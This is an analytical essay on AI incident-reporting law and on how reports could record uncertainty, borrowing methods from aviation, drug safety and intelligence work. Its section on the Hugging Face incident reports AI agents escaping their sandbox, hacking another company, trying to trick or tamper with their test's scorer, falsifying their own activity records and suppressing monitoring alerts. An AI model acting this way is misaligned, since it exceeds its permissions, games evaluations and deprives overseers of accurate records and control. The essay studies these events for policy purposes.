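Sydney's behavior would almost certainly have fallen outside all of these rules. A search chatbot is not a high-risk system under Article 73. California's law would not have covered GPT-4, the model behind Sydney, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the state's threshold. The EU's threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models is lower, at 10^25, so the code of practice could have applied. But insults, threats and a declaration of love would not have counted as serious harm to health unless they made somebody seriously ill.

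SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so under that law Deepa Gupta could have sent it a complaint like the one about Sydney. The office must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It would have had good reason to set Gupta's complaint aside, because being told "you are irrelevant and doomed" meets none of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

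OpenAI probably would not have had to file a report when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. That weekend, the company knew the model flattered people, and it had seen screenshots of some alarming answers, but no confirmed injury had become public.

The wider GPT-4o story is different because it involves a death. Under the European code, OpenAI would have had ten days to report a death after learning of it and reasonably suspecting that the model had played a part. Adam Raine's death could have met that standard by the time his parents sued in August 2025, if the rules had covered a death in California. A careful report would have concerned GPT-4o in general, because Raine died before OpenAI released the update.

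Even 500 mental health crises like those Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported would not have made a chatbot's flattery a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, because flattery is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. "Loss of control" might cover a model that encourages a suicide, but the law doesn't define the term, and a chatbot that behaves as it was trained to is an odd example of it.

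All of these rules also work badly for small effects on many people. Suppose that 1,000 users of a chatbot would have had a crisis in a given year anyway, and that its flattery causes another 100. For any one of the 1,100, the chance that the chatbot caused the crisis is about 9%. The company could reasonably deny a likely causal link in every case, even though its chatbot had harmed 100 people. Someone would have to compare crisis rates across users to find the problem, and a duty to report incidents one at a time doesn't require that.

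Grok's antisemitic posts were most likely to be reportable in Europe, because they might have broken EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Grok's use on X was probably not high-risk under Article 73, so any duty to report would have come from the code of practice. xAI signed the relevant chapter a few weeks after the posts. It would have needed to decide whether the posts broke a fundamental rights law, which is a separate question from whether old instructions or training had caused them. The posts would probably not have been reportable in California or New York, since they caused no known deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale.

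Companies rarely have to report early doubts about a chatbot's tone or personality, because these laws allow for uncertainty about what caused a harm, but much less about whether there is any harm. A tester who finds a model "slightly off" is unsure about both. Testers can also feel uneasy about harmless updates, so requiring companies to report every such doubt could overwhelm officials with false alarms.

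Two federal proposals would make reporting depend less on harm. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They include a model deceiving its developer and the loss of control of a model. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Moran, would cover attempts to evade human oversight or deceive evaluators. These triggers could catch dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, but they still wouldn't catch flattery or rudeness.

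### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI wrote that it "seems far from clear" whether state law required OpenAI to report this. Without deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, only California's fourth definition could apply. That definition requires the agents to have deceived the developer, so the answer depends partly on what they were trying to do.

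OpenAI asked two outside groups to study that question: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

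OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can't show how many agents took no part in the intrusion. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

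OpenAI still controlled much of what METR could investigate and publish. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

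METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but readers can't tell what a less diplomatic report would have contained.

### Reading the agents' motives

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. The investigators relied mainly on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often joined to find out how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted resources the whole group could use.

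The agents' situation supports this reading. Many were sure their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution. They had also found a way to produce the answer the test required, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it.

This is better evidence of motive than Grok's explanations of its suspension from X. The agents had the relevant facts and wrote their reasoning while deciding what to do, whereas Grok was guessing afterwards about someone else's decision. Still, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision, and METR couldn't rerun the main model under different conditions to check.

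There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. When METR asked a second assistant to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the act sound too concerning. METR saw no specific case of an assistant lying but could not rule it out.

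The report states its doubts about particular findings, which tells a reader much more than the word "reportedly" in the title of a database record. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but looser criteria had given estimates of around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made as small tests, and METR expected the real share to be somewhat higher. Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and the report states, "We don't know why." METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts to estimate how much it was missing, and concluded that it had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

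### Three accounts of the same attack

On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver". This seems to contradict METR. But OpenAI also wrote that in many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they already had the answer because they were thinking about the scorer. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although that group made up only 22% of the test. The agents may have started by looking for solutions and continued in order to understand the scorer.

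The public heard the simpler explanation first. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in "to steal solutions". Published accounts changed as investigators learned more. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes a dated edit that replaced strong wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections. He argues that such corrections were not a failure, though changing the claims silently would have been.

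Only OpenAI's account covers who noticed first. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. When a related security problem arose in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. As with Gupta's complaint, the information did not reach the right people in a form they could use. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the matter, so the public has no independent account of what those leaders knew.

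That gap matters for California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also called it "entirely foreseeable". METR's report can't establish whether the attack was foreseeable, because it didn't cover warnings or safeguards. The sightings in May give the claim some support, but Fischhoff's experiments are a reason to look for what OpenAI's employees wrote before they knew what the agents would do.

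The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Greenblatt wrote that the agents in the July attack "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and METR found that they tampered with records to fool the scorer. These accounts are compatible with the allegation because California was describing OpenAI's models in general and also cited a later discovery that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. But someone who read only the lawsuit could easily believe that the agents had tried to hide the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's staff.

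The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, another official account, makes a plainer mistake. It states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI and METR both say the main model was for internal research and that the company never intended to release it.

### Is a partial investigation worth having?

METR put a different emphasis on motive, measured how much evidence was missing and explained the weaknesses of its own analysis, none of which OpenAI's account alone would have provided. Outsiders could also compare companies. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Only someone with similar access to several companies could judge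 whether OpenAI's record is unusual. Such an investigator could also have compared chatbots in Grok's case, where that comparison was missing.

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the investigation's terms. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong called them "extremely restrictive" and wanted full editorial independence for investigators and laws to compel access after serious incidents. The criticism is fair, particularly about scope, because investigators who can't examine earlier warnings can explain what the agents did but not whether the company should have stopped them. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a full account could expose security weaknesses or private data, but that doesn't explain why investigators couldn't examine OpenAI's own response.

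Retelling can also blur scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary both gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts came from the later dates.

Outside investigations also take longer than the legal deadlines allow. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If the incident was reportable and the deadlines ran from that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, six days before METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, when the investigators had made one visit and seen only the first 285 transcripts. METR published its findings three weeks later, and California's law would not have required OpenAI to amend its report in response.

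## How could an incident report keep its doubts on record?

A company that must report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days often has to write the report before it knows the cause. Air accident investigators, drug safety centres and intelligence agencies routinely do the same, and their rules include several ways to record a judgment that may later prove wrong.

### Aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, sets deadlines for reporting on accidents. The country in charge of the investigation must send a preliminary report within 30 days to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The country may keep that report confidential. It should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If it can't, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary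 of the accident.

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) tells investigators to separate facts from analysis. The factual part includes conflicting evidence but no discussion of what it means. In the analysis, investigators test hypotheses against the facts, explain why they reject any of them, and label opinions as opinions. Their conclusions must keep "the same degree of certainty" as the analysis, so a factor that was "likely" in the analysis must still be "likely" in the list of causes. This rule addresses the loss of hedges that Latour and Woolgar described.

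Investigators also list what they ruled out, such as crew fatigue, and what they couldn't establish, such as which of two pilots was flying. If the evidence is too thin, they should call the cause undetermined. They may add the most likely scenario, with a qualifier, but ICAO tells them not to list possible causes, presumably so that they can't avoid a judgment by naming everything. That rule would work badly for a case like Sydney, where several explanations remained possible, because readers who saw only the most likely one would have no reason to think there were others.

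The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can change a report after finishing it. People with a direct interest in an investigation can petition the board if they have new evidence or can show that its findings are wrong, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report*. They must explain why any new evidence was not available earlier, and they can't just repeat old arguments. JD Supra quotes another rule, that the board "never officially closes an investigation". In 2015, the board received a petition about the 1959 plane crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly.

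One petition recently succeeded. It concerned a Cessna Citation jet that crashed in Indiana in November 2018. The board published its final report three years later, and Tamarack Aerospace, which made the jet's add-on wing system, asked it to reconsider. In February 2024, the board concluded that the evidence did "not sufficiently show" that the system had caused the pilot to lose control. It revised several findings and replaced its statement of probable cause. The JD Supra article praises this process, but it comes from a law firm that helped Tamarack with the petition.

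Other petitions have failed. According to Judge Griffith's opinion, the board issued separate reports on the facts and the probable cause of another crash, and named the pilot, Georgina Joshi, as the most likely cause. Her father asked the board to reconsider, but it refused, and the court held that it had no power to review the refusal. By contrast, Britain's *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Military Air Accidents at Civil Aerodromes) Regulations* (2005) requires the chief inspector to reopen any case in which he or she suspects that someone's reputation has suffered unfairly. A similar rule might have helped Colin Fraser, who denied having tricked Copilot.

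AI companies could adopt most of these practices. They also have one advantage over air accident investigators, because they can give a saved copy of a model the same prompt thousands of times, whereas a crash can't be repeated. Aviation's timetable would suit them less well, because a chatbot company may replace its model several times in two years. ICAO cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that became public, 25% did so within a year and 65% within two years. AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB, which collects the evidence itself and keeps a public file that anyone may review under regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

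### Drug safety

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient usually can't be sure, because the illness or another drug might have caused the same symptoms. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden developed a grading system for such cases with the national centres in the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. Assessors look at the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (*dechallenge*). In some cases they also know what happened when the patient took it again (*rechallenge*).

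| Grade | Criteria for a suspected drug reaction | A chatbot case that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains it; plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised reaction; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary | None of the main cases clearly does |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge needed | The "Nerdy" reward and ChatGPT's goblins |
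| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could also explain it; information about stopping may be missing or unclear | The thumbs-up reward and GPT-4o's flattery |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other causes are plausible | News coverage as the origin of Sydney's hostility |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are already examining it | Gupta's complaint on the day it arrived |
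| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it | Tay's undictated posts, for anyone without Microsoft's logs |

Most drug reports are "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of those grades and move up or down if the evidence fits the next one better. The last two grades are especially useful for reports about chatbots, because readers can tell from them whether an answer may still come ("conditional") or is not expected ("unassessable").

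A rollback is a kind of dechallenge, which means removing a suspected cause to see whether the problem stops. It is weak evidence if other things change at the same time, as they did when Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations. Long conversations therefore remain a "possible" cause of Bing's misbehavior, however sensible that explanation sounds.

Rechallenge is rarely ethical in medicine because it could harm the patient again, but engineers can restore a suspected change on a private copy of a chatbot. xAI ran something like an accidental rechallenge when it restored Grok's "politically incorrect" line, but its other changes made this a poor test.

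The system would need some adjustment for AI. It is designed to grade one suspect at a time, but a chatbot incident may involve the model, the prompt, a search result and the user, each of which would need its own grade. A chatbot's answers also vary randomly, so reintroducing a change once and getting a normal answer proves little. Grading one complaint also doesn't show whether there is a wider problem. UMC's *Clinical assessment* notes that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one case report.

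### Intelligence

American intelligence analysts have to separate how likely something is from how good their evidence is. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and most people would be very confident of that figure. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but learning that one team's goalkeeper is injured could change the estimate.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives analysts seven terms for likelihood: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the sources and on the reasoning. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

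In the Grok case, an analyst could show readers which missing evidence matters by writing, "The old instructions very likely contributed to the posts. We have moderate confidence in this because xAI described experiments but published no counts."

The directive also requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives, state the assumptions behind their argument and, where appropriate, list *indicators*, meaning future observations that would change their minds. If they change a published judgment, they must explain what new information or reasoning led them to do so.

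The two scales are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Researchers at the National Intelligence University gave the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia and then reports low confidence in that judgment. They called this nonsensical, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain.

Percentages can also confuse readers when explanations overlap. An investigator could reasonably think there was a 70% chance that a new prompt contributed to Juniper's rudeness and a 60% chance that the update did. The figures add up to 130% because both may have contributed, but a reader could easily take them for a mistake, or conclude that the prompt was the cause because it has the higher number. UMC's grades are probably safer for describing causes. The intelligence rules on evidence, indicators and changed judgments would work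 in incident reports with little change.

### Proposals for AI

The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to let countries collect comparable reports. It has 29 criteria, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal selected from 88 candidates in four existing systems (*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025). Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident.

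For that last question, submitters can choose one or more of six categories, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", or write in another. Like the AI Incident Database's but-for test, the question is about how the AI is linked to the harm, not why the AI misbehaved. Optional boxes cover training data, the model and misuse, but none is specifically for the system prompt, which was in dispute for both Grok and GPT-4o. The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the problem are also optional.

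The 29 criteria don't include confidence or a history of revisions. An early reporter who doesn't know how the AI was involved would have to guess or write "unknown" under "other". If a submitter ticks both "direct cause" and "human error", readers can't tell whether both applied or the submitter was unsure. The "potential" labels in the AI Incident Database have the same problem. Perset and colleagues do plan to let people add to existing reports, and they describe the framework as a base that others can extend.

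Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends collecting more information about causes. Its "mechanism of harm" component should capture "all plausible contributing factors", with technical factors listed separately from others such as weak governance or misuse. The brief would also require companies to submit model cards, system cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of a model, the system around it and its training data. These documents usually describe a product in general, but an investigator needs the exact version and prompt that produced a particular answer.

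Dixon and Frase acknowledge that some information won't be apparent when someone first files a report, and they want an independent agency like the NTSB to find it. Their components include no place to record how sure anyone is of a factor, or what an earlier version of the report contained. A company could therefore fill in every part of the form, change its explanation a month later and leave no trace of the first one.

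Other proposals focus on the institutional design of reporting systems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven design dimensions, starting with the policy goal. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens, would have AI providers define in advance what counts as an incident. Some of Gwern's readers made a similar suggestion about warning shots. Defining incidents in advance would make it harder to decide afterwards that an embarrassing event had never qualified.

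### A sample record for Sydney

An incident report would need only a few additions to these proposals to preserve doubts about what happened. It would contain the observation in the reporter's own words, the exact model version and prompt, the rival explanations with evidence for and against each, a confidence label, the name of whoever made the judgment, and the evidence that would settle the question. Later entries would be dated and would never overwrite earlier ones.

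The following entries show how this could have worked for Sydney. To limit hindsight bias, each uses only evidence available by its date, but knowing how the story continued still makes it easier to choose which explanations to list.

| Field | Entry for 23 November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Observation | "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving." Deepa Gupta reports that it became rude after a comparison with a robot, and quotes it as saying "You are irrelevant and doomed." |
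| Version and prompt | A chatbot called "Sidney", possibly part of Bing. Model version, system prompt and full conversation unknown; ask the Bing team. |
| Explanations | A one-off answer; provocation; a fault in the model or its instructions; a mistaken or invented complaint. All conditional. |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low. One person's account, which nobody has checked. |
| Judged by | Support staff, without access to logs |
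| What would settle it | The logged conversation, then repeated runs of it on the same version |

The support representative can fill in this entry without understanding the complaint, because she only has to write down what she doesn't know and who might. If she had written "Ask the Bing team", the complaint could have reached somebody who recognised the name.

By the end of February 2023, there was much more evidence, and an outside reviewer could have graded the explanations separately.

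| Explanation, as of 28 February 2023 | For | Against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off answer | Chatbots answer partly at random | Many other users have met similar hostility | Unlikely |
| An invented complaint | Microsoft has not authenticated the replies | Gupta knew the code name and the manner in November | Unlikely |
| Provocation | Roose asked about a "shadow self" | Gupta did little to provoke it | Possible |
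| Long conversations | Roose talked with it for two hours | The *Avatar* quarrel began with a simple question | Possible |
| News stories it found online | It complained about its own coverage | Gupta's complaint came before the coverage | Unlikely as the origin |
| No RLHF | It repeats itself, and ChatGPT is rarely hostile | Other differences from ChatGPT could explain this | Possible |
| A larger model that is harder to correct | Microsoft called it more powerful than ChatGPT | The supporting study didn't test correction | Possible |

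A full entry would also cover the system prompt and the theory that Sydney was a character from the training text. The reviewer could have high confidence that the hostility was real, because so many people had seen it, but low confidence in any account of its cause. Microsoft could have narrowed the list of possible causes by rerunning the same conversations while changing only their length, the prompt or the model.

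The next two entries show which claims new evidence did and didn't change.

| Claim | 28 February 2023 | 14 March 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 | Possible | Confirmed by Microsoft | No change |
| It had no RLHF | Possible | No change; Microsoft confirmed only the model | No change; OpenAI's reported warning fits several explanations |
| Its size made it hard to correct | Possible | Possible; watch whether GPT-4 also threatens people in ChatGPT | Unlikely as the main cause, since it did not become known for this |
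| Gupta had been talking to GPT-4 | Unlikely; Microsoft refers to "earlier models" | No change | Possible; Microsoft reportedly confirms testing GPT-4 in India, but the logs are not public |

Putting the first two claims in separate rows would have made it harder for Gwern to mistakenly think that Microsoft had confirmed both. The April entry would also need a note that the missing safety approval concerns how Microsoft made its decision, not why the chatbot insulted people.

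A continuously updated record would have more entries, including one for Microsoft's denial that the Indian test involved GPT-4. When the company later reversed itself, the denial would have stayed in the record, with the date of each statement.

### Lawsuits and excuses

A company's lawyers may object that any recorded doubt would help someone who wants to sue. Air accident investigations have some protection from this because they have a different purpose from trials. ICAO says their only aim is to prevent accidents. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, although courts can hear the facts its investigators collected.

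AI companies have no comparable protection, so the worry is reasonable. But a vague public statement carries legal risks too. Florida has used OpenAI's account of one GPT-4o update as evidence about the whole model, and a record that named the exact version would be harder to apply so broadly. Lawmakers could keep the analysis in an incident record out of court while leaving the facts available as evidence. Bereaved families might object that the analysis is where a company would admit what it knew, and no reporting format can resolve that conflict.

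The opposite objection is that companies would welcome a form that lets them be unsure. After Tay, Microsoft could have listed five possible causes and stopped there. The record therefore needs to state what evidence would settle the question and who holds it. "Unassessable because Microsoft has not released the logs" would be much less comfortable for the company than "unassessable because no logs exist".

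Neutral wording can also hide responsibility. To avoid assigning blame, ICAO recommends replacing "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" with a statement that the aircraft crossed the runway threshold 16 knots too fast. The replacement is more precise and helps investigators think about prevention. But xAI's statement that a software change had "triggered an unintended action" was similarly worded, and it left readers unable to tell who had approved the change or whether anyone had tested it. ICAO warns investigators not to omit a cause just because readers might infer blame from it.

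The entry for who made the judgment matters for the same reason. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO added guidance on investigators' conflicts of interest to Annex 13 in 2026. For most chatbot incidents, the investigator is the company that built the product. Readers should at least be able to see that and read any dissent beside the official finding. ICAO lets countries that disagree with a draft on technical points append their comments to the final report. A similar arrangement would have put METR's and OpenAI's different accounts of the agents' motives in one document.

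### Long forms, rough labels and urgent fixes

People who have just received a strange answer from a model won't fill in a long form, and even professionals struggle to finish long reports. Of 269 air accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% led to a published final report, according to airline industry data cited by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Many interim statements were missing or just repeated earlier ones.

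Reporting an incident should therefore take the public little effort. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for citizens, covering the incident, the system and the circumstances. A "report this answer" button could attach the model version, the prompt and, with the user's permission, the conversation. Staff would write a full record only for complaints that passed triage. If a company received 10,000 complaints a month and each full record took three hours, writing records for all of them would take 30,000 hours, but writing them for 1% would take 300. The company would still need to keep the short reports, because a complaint like Gupta's may not look important until three months later.

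The objection about false precision is the hardest to answer. NIU found that American agencies disagreed about what their confidence levels meant and that most analysts appeared to default to "moderate". Readers learn nothing from a label that is nearly always the same. Words aren't a safe alternative to numbers, because people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty (Dhami, 2018). Dhami also cites research on Canadian analysts who avoided numbers partly because others could use them to check the analysts' performance, but making that check possible is a good reason to use numbers.

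UMC acknowledges that no grading system of this kind has produced a precise and reliable estimate of how likely a drug is to be responsible. Its grades are still useful because each has published criteria, so a critic can point to any that a case fails. AI records could work similarly, with "possible" meaning that the timing fits but another cause could explain the fault. If a company has room for only the label or the evidence, it should keep the evidence, because a reader can use it to work out a rough label but can't recover the evidence from a label.

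Urgent fixes don't need to wait for any of this. Under Annex 13, investigators must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an investigation, and the authority that receives the recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done or explain why it won't act. xAI was right to switch off Grok's text replies before it knew the cause. A company making an urgent fix should first save the model, the prompts, the search results and a sample of conversations, if it can do so without delaying the fix. It can then write "withdrawn as a precaution; cause unknown", which would discourage people from treating the withdrawal as an explanation of what went wrong.

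### Do such records improve later judgments?

Other fields have long experience with this problem, but the evidence from them is limited. The NTSB's reversal on the Citation crash shows that a record open to revision can change more than five years after the event. It doesn't show how often such changes make a report more accurate. The petitioner also had a commercial interest in the result.

UMC says standard grading reduces disagreement between assessors, but warns that grading can't prove a connection or turn uncertainty into certainty. Agreement is useful when many people have to sort thousands of reports, but two assessors who follow the same criteria may make the same mistake.

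The record of confidence levels in intelligence work is more discouraging. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction included confidence levels without explaining them, and its analysis, completed before the invasion, was flawed. Congress and the agencies then introduced stricter rules. Yet NIU concluded, in a paper with information up to April 2019, that after years of revised guidance, confidence levels had still not been shown to give accurate insight into uncertainty.

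There is a reasonable case that structured records make judgments more consistent and errors easier to correct, but little evidence that they improve the first judgment. Researchers could test the effect on chatbot incidents fairly cheaply. They could give one group an ordinary summary of the Sydney case and another group the dated entries, with the same facts in both. A month later, they could ask everyone what had caused the hostility and count how many people wrongly answered that Microsoft had confirmed a lack of RLHF. If that mistake was equally common in both groups, the extra fields would not have helped people avoid it.
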